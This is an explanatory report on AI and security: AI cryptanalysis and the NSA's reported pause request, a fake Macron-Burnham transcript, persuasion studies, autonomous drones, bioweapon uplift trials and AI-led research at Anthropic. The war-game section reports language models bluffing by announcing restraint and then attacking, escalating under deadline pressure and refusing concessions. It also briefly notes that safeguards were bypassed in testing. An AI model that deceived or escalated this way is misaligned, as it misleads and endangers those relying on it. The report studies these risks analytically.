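Some weeks before its public warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small team was to do any further work in coordination with the agency. The New York Times reported this on 3 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei adds that Google had also, to a lesser extent, told the government of faster progress than expected, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

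Accounts differ on what happened next. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. According to Abdullahi's *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (2026), Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering restrictions. In Soghoian's summary of the same report, the NSA had already shut down the research and was proposing rules for any that resumed, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings.

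Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention the request in their statement. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner, instead of "several years out".

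They announced no pause, however, and justified testing models for this ability before release as a way to give defenders time. They may have stopped some work privately while rejecting a halt in principle. They are hurrying to replace their own cryptography, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously, since moving large systems so quickly is expensive.

### Why replacing a method takes years

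A bank that wants to replace RSA first has to find out where it uses RSA, which may include its website, app, cash machines, backups and links to other banks. Suppliers wrote most of that software, so the bank has to wait for their new versions and test them. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop RSA, so the bank can be stuck accepting RSA because of a single old cash machine.

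Some equipment can't switch to post-quantum cryptography. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature takes up 2,420, which may be too much for a small sensor or an old smart card. Other devices check updates with a public key built permanently into a chip, so the owner has to replace the device.

Official timetables allow for this. The British dates come from the NCSC's *PQC migration roadmap unveiled*, and the American dates come from a June 2026 executive order, which Cybersecurity Dive describes.

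| Deadline | Who | What they should have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | UK organisations | Found the cryptography that needs replacing and made a plan |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | Replaced the methods for agreeing on keys in their most valuable systems |
| 2031 | UK organisations | Upgraded their highest-priority systems |
| End of 2031 | US federal agencies | Replaced the signatures in their most valuable systems |
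| 2035 | UK organisations | Replaced everything |

These dates may now be too late. Soghoian says NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. The NCSC has kept its dates, but Whitehouse said they "aren't optional". Even before the discoveries, Valsorda had concluded that the work had to be finished by 2029 because of quantum computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Go maintainer joins collective klaxon about encryption-breaking quantum computers*.

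Rushed work can leave security gaps, which is partly why the NCSC spread the change over several phases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. Soghoian fears a hurried version of the year 2000 upgrade, without its years of planning and testing, and expects some important systems to go down. The new methods could also turn out to be weak, as HAWK did. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* therefore advises organisations to build systems that let them swap one method for another. This may make the next replacement much easier.

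Ordinary users have less to do. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The 70% figure doesn't cover digital signatures, which websites also have to replace.

### Data copied today

Replacing an encryption method doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now, store it cheaply and decrypt it when a better attack or a quantum computer becomes available. The NSA says adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose, in an advisory reprinted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). President Trump gave the same danger as a reason to hurry in the June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026).

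A simple rule, which the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed, shows who should worry. Data is at risk if

years needed to replace the method + years the data must stay secret > years until somebody can break the method

Suppose a foreign ministry starts replacing its encryption at the end of 2026 and finishes at the end of 2031, and a rival can break the old method from the end of 2036. A message sent just before the change is complete, which has to stay secret for 20 years, would become readable 15 years too early. Under the rule, 5 years of replacement plus 20 years of secrecy makes 25, far more than the 10 years until the rival can break the old method. An old bank password would be no use to the rival in 2036 if its owner had changed it in 2032.

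Intelligence agencies are among the most exposed, since revealing an informant's name can endanger that person for the rest of their life. The risk is different for signatures, because a forger who breaks a signature method in 2036 can't go back and log in to a bank in 2031. This is probably one reason the American deadline for key-agreement methods comes a year before the one for signatures.

### Whether to restrict the research

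The long repair time is the best reason to restrict research on new attacks. A software maker can often patch a flaw within days, but if somebody steals a mathematical attack in 2027, many organisations will be exposed until the 2030s. VandeHei notes that the companies that hold the findings are also responsible for their own security. Restricting the research would leave them with fewer attacks that could leak.

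Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about publishing discoveries, especially when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people can trust a cryptographic method only because many researchers have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries can keep looking for weaknesses if American companies stop. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though this doesn't weaken her argument.

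In a passage that Willison (2026) reprints, Green says there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old cryptographic methods. Researchers can discard weak candidates such as HAWK before anyone depends on them. He makes an exception if AI solves all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, since there would then be nothing safe to move to.

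The value of a pause depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third company with a similar model could find them too. The rumours about P-256 make them easier to find, just as a rumour about PHP was enough for Chainguard. A pause might delay a rival by some months, but the replacement work will take years, so Goldwasser's case against a complete halt is the stronger one.

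Her case is weaker against the other part of the NSA's reported request, a small team that keeps working under tight security. Such a team could still warn defenders, and the findings could be stolen from fewer places. But independent cryptographers couldn't check the results, and organisations would have to spend heavily based on the claims of a few companies and an intelligence agency.

The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so a "first look" at each finding would let it exploit a weakness before anyone else knew to repair it. Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government and let outside cryptographers receive briefings and discuss them publicly.

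## How AI can speed up conflict

Metreweli's broadest claim about AI was that it was being used "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust", according to AP's report in AsiaOne. AI could do this by making deception easier, by leaving governments less time to work out what a hostile act means, or by letting weapons find and attack targets with less human help. The public evidence is strongest for weapons and weakest for the only case she mentioned, the fake call between Burnham and Macron, which shows little sign of AI.

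### What AI makes cheaper

A propagandist has to write a false story, translate it, adapt it to different readers and get it in front of them. AI makes the first three steps almost free. Suppose a person paid £15 an hour writes ten tailored messages an hour. A million messages would cost £1.5 million. If a language model can produce them for a tenth of a penny each, a million would cost £1,000, and Japanese or Polish versions would cost about the same. To tailor the messages, the sender only has to give the model details from each reader's social media profile, such as a son in the army.

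DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian campaign, began using an OpenAI model in September 2023 to rewrite other people's articles. Morgan Wack and colleagues found in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that its daily output then more than doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment with 880 people, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study didn't show that the extra articles changed anyone's mind outside the survey.

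Influence operations still find it hard to reach readers. Platforms delete fake accounts, and most people scroll past posts from strangers. OpenAI has repeatedly closed accounts that belonged to Russian and Chinese influence operations, and found that most of these operations had reached few real people. AI may also help them reach more, because a fake account that can hold a conversation is harder to spot than one that posts the same link all day. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that thousands of such accounts could coordinate and learn which messages work, but this is mostly a forecast.

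### The Macron and Burnham transcript

The fake call was a written transcript. According to *Фейкова «стенограма» Макрона й Бернема спричинила дипломатичну ескалацію Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua, the transcript first appeared on 30 November on an anonymous publishing service and a South African news site. The next day, an account called Well-wisher81 posted it on the blogging platform Medium as two pages of Japanese with an English translation. The account had never posted anything else and didn't explain why the pages were in Japanese.

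The Insider's *Japanese translation errors point to Russian origins of fake Burnham-Macron transcript* (2026) translates the text in full. In it, the two leaders agree on 16 October that Ukraine must keep fighting until at least 2029. They also want Russia to lose Crimea and Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The fictional Burnham offers MI6's help against "troublemakers" in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and says MI6's experts are sure that Russia would not use nuclear weapons to keep Kaliningrad.

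Hardly anyone noticed it until about 9 p.m. Moscow time on 2 December. Then a pro-war Telegram channel and Alexander Kots, a war correspondent for a large Russian newspaper, wrote about it within minutes of each other, according to Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet. The state news agencies RIA Novosti and TASS cited Kots. By 9:27 the foreign ministry's spokeswoman was denouncing the two leaders' "chauvinism". h.ua reports more than 1,900 Telegram posts in three hours.

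The Russian government then treated the transcript as a real threat. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said he had "all grounds to believe the transcript is authentic" but gave no evidence, according to The New Indian Express' *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026). Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of the Security Council, conceded that it might be fake but still raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. On 3 December the Defence Ministry claimed that European leaders planned to isolate Kaliningrad with drones by the start of 2027. Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors, on Thursday according to AFP and on Friday according to CBS News' *France, U.K. call Russia's claim of annexation discussion a "crude attempt"* (2026). Lithuania tightened its guard on the Kaliningrad border, h.ua reports.

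The fake was quickly discredited. Lavrov had spoken of a leaked recording, but the ministry's link led to the Medium post, which had no audio (Teige, 2026, *Kremlin Pushes Fake Macron–Burnham Call*). British officials told the Financial Times that the leaders hadn't spoken on 16 October. The transcript has grammatical errors in both languages (Lisova, 2026, *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript*), including "we must make ensure" in the English. On 4 December the two governments said "We vehemently deny the existence of this call" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace*). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said people could see through it "a mile off" (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UK top diplomat slams 'desperate' Russia tactics over Burnham-Macron call 'nonsense'*).

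Nobody has proved who wrote the transcript. Anonymous sources close to the Kremlin's domestic policy team blamed the Social Design Agency, a Moscow consultancy that works for the presidential administration, according to Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia’s fake transcript of a call between Macron* (2026). The agency is a plausible suspect because Britain, the European Union and the United States have all sanctioned it for earlier campaigns, which included copies of real newspapers' websites filled with false stories. One theory is that Moscow wanted a reason to exclude Europe from peace talks. The Kremlin insists the transcript is genuine, and Russia has repeatedly denied waging hybrid warfare, as Reuters notes in The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats*.

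The little evidence available suggests that a person produced the Japanese text. InternetUA's *Очевидний фейк* (2026) reports that Takashi Hirano, a Japanese journalist who lives in Ukraine, concluded that a careless human had translated it from Russian, because a machine would not have made its mistakes. He found that the text mixes two widths of digit in the same line, spells out a word that any Japanese writer would put in characters, and drops a letter as students of the language often do. It also renders "Andy" as something like "Enji", which makes sense if the translator was working from the name in Cyrillic.

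His analysis covers only the translation. Somebody could have used a language model to draft the Russian original, or added errors to disguise where it came from. But AI would have improved this fake very little. The people behind it didn't need good Japanese, many versions or a cloned voice, because they had state news agencies and a foreign minister to spread it. Much of its audience was Russian, and Meduza's *How Russian propaganda is using a fake Macron–Burnham conversation to frighten Russians* (2026) describes how pro-Kremlin media rushed to publish it in Russia.

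The episode is a much better fit for the other half of Metreweli's claim, about mistrust. A clumsy text led to nuclear threats and a diplomatic protest within about two days. Better fakes would also make true denials less convincing, and guilty people could dismiss real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Video may lose that advantage as people learn how easily AI can fake it.

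### Experiments on persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion test conversations, which a propagandist without AI could not hold with millions of people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg of the AI Security Institute and colleagues had British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with the model for about nine minutes. Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with voters before three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025).

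| Subject | Participants | Effect on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 707 British political issues | 76,977 | Up to 15.9 points, with the most persuasive set-up |
| US election, 2024 | 2,306 | Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards Harris; Harris supporters moved 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canadian and Polish elections, 2025 | 3,648 | Opponents of a candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate |

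These are large effects for politics. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times what researchers had measured for American campaign videos in earlier elections.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made a model persuasive, and their results don't support Metreweli's emphasis on personalised messages. Giving the model information about the participant added less than one point on average. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The successful models used many factual claims in their replies, and more of those claims were wrong as the models became more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were wrong.

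Francesco Salvi and colleagues had found more support for personalisation in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In short debates with 900 people, a model given its opponent's age, education and politics had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human debater did. Without those details, it had no statistically significant advantage over a human. The British experiment was about 85 times larger and tried several ways of personalising, so its estimate of a small effect deserves more weight. But neither study gave a model the kind of intimate record a state could assemble from stolen messages.

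Influence outside an experiment is much harder to achieve. The participants were paid to read every reply, and no rival was arguing back. The effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of it remained a month later. Suppose a hostile government has a model that moves people ten points, and 2% of a population is willing to talk to it. After a month the average shift across the country is

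10 points × 2% × 40% = 0.08 points

That could matter in a very close election, but it wouldn't divide a nation. A shift on a survey scale also doesn't mean someone will vote differently, let alone support a war.

Propaganda could have more effect if it reaches a chatbot that people already consult. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year that few humans read, and some researchers think they are written for AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the stories in about 33% of their answers. A later audit by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of about 5%. They thought the chatbots used the network mainly on obscure subjects, where reliable sources had published little. The rates probably differ because the audits asked different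 questions, and ordinary users ask fewer questions that closely match a propagandist's story.

### How governments misread one another

A severed undersea cable is harder to interpret than an armoured column crossing a border. The cause may be sabotage or a dragged anchor, and if it was sabotage, the victim may not know for weeks who ordered it. Metreweli argued that such sub-threshold attacks make miscalculation more likely, because there are no settled norms for how the victim should respond. The other side can't predict the response either, so each government has to guess what the other intends. She didn't explain how autonomous tools would add to the danger, but they would most likely do so by giving officials less time. If an attack unfolds in minutes, or a government believes it might, officials have to respond before they know what happened.

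She had seen a crude attempt to exploit this a few weeks earlier in Kyiv, where fake air raid alerts warned of an incoming nuclear attack. False alerts are dangerous even when sent by mistake. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii sent a false missile alert to the whole state, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it on people's phones.

Metreweli somewhat overstates the lack of rules. In 2015 UN members endorsed 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The rules for responding to cyberattacks are vaguer. NATO has said since 2021 that a series of them might count as an armed attack on a member, but it deliberately doesn't say how severe they would have to be.

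Her conclusion is more open to dispute. Russia and its opponents have exchanged hacking, sabotage and airspace violations for years without starting a wider war. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations rarely escalate, partly because governments can deny them or play them down. Uncertainty about who was responsible can give a leader who wants to avoid war good reason to wait.

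A missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022 shows both possibilities. Early press reports cited an American official as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member, and some politicians demanded a response. Poland and its allies had time to correct the mistake. They waited, and by the next day they had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile.

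### A stopped train to Kaliningrad

A hypothetical crisis shows how AI might remove that time. Suppose that one night in January 2027 a faulty power supply disables the signals on the railway that carries Russian goods through Lithuania to Kaliningrad, and a fuel train stops near the border. Russian commanders don't know the cause, but they remember their Defence Ministry's claim that Europe would try to isolate the region at about this time. Within minutes, AI-generated videos of Lithuanian soldiers blocking the line appear online.

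Suppose a Russian warning system combines railway data, radio traffic and social media, and reports that a blockade has begun. The system raises the alarm in 90% of real blockades, but also in 10% of harmless breakdowns. How much the alarm should worry the commanders depends on how likely they thought a blockade was before they heard it.

| Chance of a blockade before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
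|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 20% | 69% |

The system is equally reliable in both rows. A commander who starts from 2% has good reason to check, while one who has absorbed a month of propaganda may feel ready to act. A government's propaganda can mislead its own officers this way even if the people who invented it never believed it.

The commanders send drones to look at the train. Lithuanian air defence software classifies them as an attack and recommends shooting them down within 40 seconds. The officer on duty agrees. Russia has lost drones beside a train it believes Lithuania has seized, and Lithuania believes it has fought off a raid. A railway engineer would need about three hours to find the faulty power supply. The crisis ends with a repair if both governments wait that long, but the engineer's report comes too late if either has a procedure that calls for a response within ten minutes.

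People could make all of these mistakes without AI. But AI makes the false videos easier to produce, speeds up the alarm, and gives a confident recommendation to an officer who has 40 seconds to disagree. How often real officers would accept such advice is unknown.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how AI models might behave in real ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested three models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state against another model. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

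The models fought 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In 20 of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller type meant for a battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the violence. They also bluffed by announcing restraint and then attacking.

Payne built accidents into the game, so an action sometimes turned out more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident and could misread it as deliberate. This happened in 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but when it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won three quarters of the time. A model that seems restrained in a relaxed test may therefore behave very differently under pressure.

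Earlier studies had found the same tendency in weaker models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put five of them in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended with a nuclear launch. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but barely changed their behaviour when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

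These games are poor evidence of what a government would do. A model has nothing at stake in a simulated war, and it may treat the exercise as a story that needs a climax. Payne's rules rewarded taking territory, which discourages concessions, and 21 games is a small sample. Humans have been far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons in such exercises. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found that American officials and experts rarely used them in Cold War games, even when the scenario pushed them to do so. No government has said that it would let a language model decide on a nuclear strike.

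The games are more useful as a warning about AI advice. A staff officer might ask a model to list options or predict an enemy's reaction, and a leader in a hurry might see only the result. If models tend to rule out concessions, that could narrow the leader's choices even though no one handed the decision to a model.

### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

AI is already making battlefield decisions faster than people can. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most weapons that the press calls autonomous don't meet that definition, and the differences are easiest to see in drones.

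| Degree of autonomy | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Keeps the drone steady | Flies it and picks the target |
| Terminal guidance | Follows the chosen target for the last few hundred metres | Picks the target and orders the attack |
| Supervised autonomy | Finds and attacks targets | Watches and can stop an attack |
| Full autonomy | Finds and attacks targets | Chooses the area and launches the drone |

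Terminal guidance spread in Ukraine because of jamming. A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot by radio, and the enemy can block the signal as the drone approaches. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle while the signal is still good, and a small computer on the drone compares each new image with the marked one to steer towards the vehicle. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that this kind of software raised the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to one or two.

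Ukraine has also used drones that coordinate with one another. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with one scout drone and two bombers. People chose the target area and approved the attack, while the drones worked out which would strike and when. The work took three people instead of nine. When Swarmer sold shares in New York in March 2026, it reported that its software had been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The figure is the company's own, given while it was seeking investors, and doesn't show how much the software decided on each flight.

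Russia may have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators had found a powerful AI computer in the wreckage. This is good evidence of what the drone could do, but not of whether a person approved a particular attack. The difference between terminal guidance and full autonomy can also be a matter of settings, since software that recognises a tank after a pilot has marked it is close to software that looks for a tank.

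Individual attacks now need fewer people and less time, and jamming no longer stops them, but the war as a whole has hardly sped up. According to Metreweli, Russia gained very little ground in 2026 despite enormous losses. Cheap, accurate drones are probably one reason the front moves so slowly, because they make it dangerous for either army to move in the open.

The bigger danger is that two sides' systems could react to each other before people can intervene. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs responding to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes, though prices soon recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two hostile armies have no equivalent body to halt their systems. Nobody has documented such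 a chain reaction between weapons.

Older automated weapons show that human supervision can be weak when decisions must be made quickly. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had seconds to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

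### AI for warning and restraint

The same speed can give people more time to think. If software sorts a day's satellite images in ten minutes, and no one brings the deadline forward, analysts have the rest of the day to question the result. In the Kaliningrad crisis, a system could have compared the videos with satellite images of the railway line, found the same fault in last year's records, and shown the commanders that a breakdown was still a reasonable explanation. Its designers would have to reward it for flagging doubts, and a military buyer may prefer a system that sounds certain.

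Models also differ in how readily they escalate, so designers and buyers have some choice. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested several models on hundreds of foreign policy scenarios for the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Some models were much more likely than others to recommend force, and the same model could be more aggressive on behalf of one country than another. An army can run such tests before it relies on a model, but Payne's deadlines show that the tests would have to include time pressure.

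Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot could do the same for a reader who asks whether Burnham and Macron really planned a blockade, if it has good sources.

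The case for keeping a person in charge of nuclear alarms rests partly on an incident in September 1983. A Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he didn't trust the new system, so he reported it as a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. An AI system trained on many such errors might have recognised the reflection sooner than Petrov could, but there have been very few real nuclear alarms to learn from.

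## Chemical and biological weapons, and AI beyond human control

Two of Metreweli's warnings, that AI could help people obtain weapons of mass destruction and that it could move beyond human control, concern things that haven't happened, so there are no incidents to study. The best evidence on weapons comes from experiments in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of the tasks involved. The best evidence on control comes mostly from AI companies' internal measurements.

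### What faster access would mean

Autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield in Ukraine, but whether AI increases the danger from chemical and biological weapons is still an open question. Much of what someone would need to read to make them has been in libraries for decades, so a model adds to the danger only if it lets a person do something they couldn't do with books and a search engine, or do it much sooner.

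Researchers call this difference uplift, and they measure it much as doctors test a drug. They recruit people with similar training and randomly assign them to use the internet either alone or with an AI model. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the experts who mark the results don't know who had the model.

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Some studies report a ratio instead, which can mislead. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but the second gives far more people the ability. Volunteers in these trials write a plan, answer questions about laboratory problems, or practise similar skills on safe material, rather than make a weapon.

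### On paper and in the laboratory

Early trials found little. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024, and neither found a statistically significant effect.

By 2025 models were a real help with written work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of biology problems.

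*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The table's counts for Active Site are calculated from its published percentages.

| Trial | Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
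|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Write a plan | Average score 25% | Average score 63% |
| Active Site, 2026 | Complete the whole laboratory sequence | 5 of 76 people | 4 of 77 people |
| Active Site, 2026 | Grow cells, one task in the sequence | 42 of 76 people | 53 of 77 people |

Almost nobody finished the sequence, with or without AI. The trial was therefore poor at detecting whether AI helped people finish it, because one or two more successes would have reversed the result. Across the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The models dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have been released since.

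Nearly all of these trials are about biology. The public evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner, so Metreweli's warning about them depends more on what MI6 knows privately.

### Materials and skill

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, laboratories and plenty of money. It killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even state programmes struggled, because much of the necessary skill came from teams' practical experience and didn't transfer through documents. A chatbot can't supply that experience or the controlled materials.

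The reply is that models are becoming good at working out why an experiment failed, as an experienced colleague would. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists who could search the internet answered 22% correctly in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The AI Security Institute found that the best models gave up to 90% better troubleshooting advice than people with doctorates.

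Small improvements can also add up over a long project. If a project has ten steps and a person has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, the chance of finishing is about 0.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of finishing becomes 0.6%, six times as high. But one hard step can cancel most of this gain. If the person has only a 1% chance of obtaining a controlled material, the chance of finishing can't exceed 1%, however good the advice is. Suppliers' checks on their customers therefore still matter a great deal.

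A trained biologist with a laboratory is probably a bigger worry than the novices in these trials. They already have the practical skills and can buy ordinary supplies without attracting attention, so they may lack only advice. Few public studies test people like this.

Companies try to make their models refuse dangerous requests. The AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but this is getting harder. Finding a method that worked across biological requests took about ten minutes of expert time for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These safeguards offer little protection in open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove them.

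The evidence supports a modest version of Metreweli's claim. AI speeds up learning and planning, and probably helps somewhat with laboratory work. No public trial shows novices with AI completing the kind of work a biological weapon would require at a much higher rate than novices with only the internet, and there is no known attack in which AI was decisive.

### What recursive self-improvement means

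Metreweli called recursive self-improvement "imminent" without defining the term. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

People often use the phrase for any of three situations. In AI assistance, a researcher decides what to try and a model writes the code. In AI-led research, the model chooses and runs the experiments within a project while a person supervises. In self-sustaining acceleration, each new model speeds up research enough that the next one arrives even sooner, without a matching increase in staff or computers.

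AI-led research doesn't automatically become self-sustaining, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In simplified form,

months to the next model = months to the last one × growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research speed

If the first model takes 12 months to produce and each later one is 1.5 times as hard, the outcome depends on how much each model speeds up the research.

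| Each model makes research | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 times as fast | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

In the top row, AI helps every time and might even do all the work, but progress still slows down. Only the bottom row shows the runaway process that many people imagine when they hear the term.

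### What happens inside Anthropic

AI already assists with AI development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In a standard test, the company asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

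Claude has also led at least one research project. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

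In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on whether they can distinguish leading from assisting. Another Anthropic test shows how much such results can depend on the cases chosen. Claude models suggested the next step in real research sessions, and a separate Claude compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The separate Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but rated the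 models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how important that work is. If Claude leads 26 routine projects out of 100 and people lead the few that determine how good the next model is, people still control the pace.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, looked at whether AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. It spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of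 the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training had not caused it.

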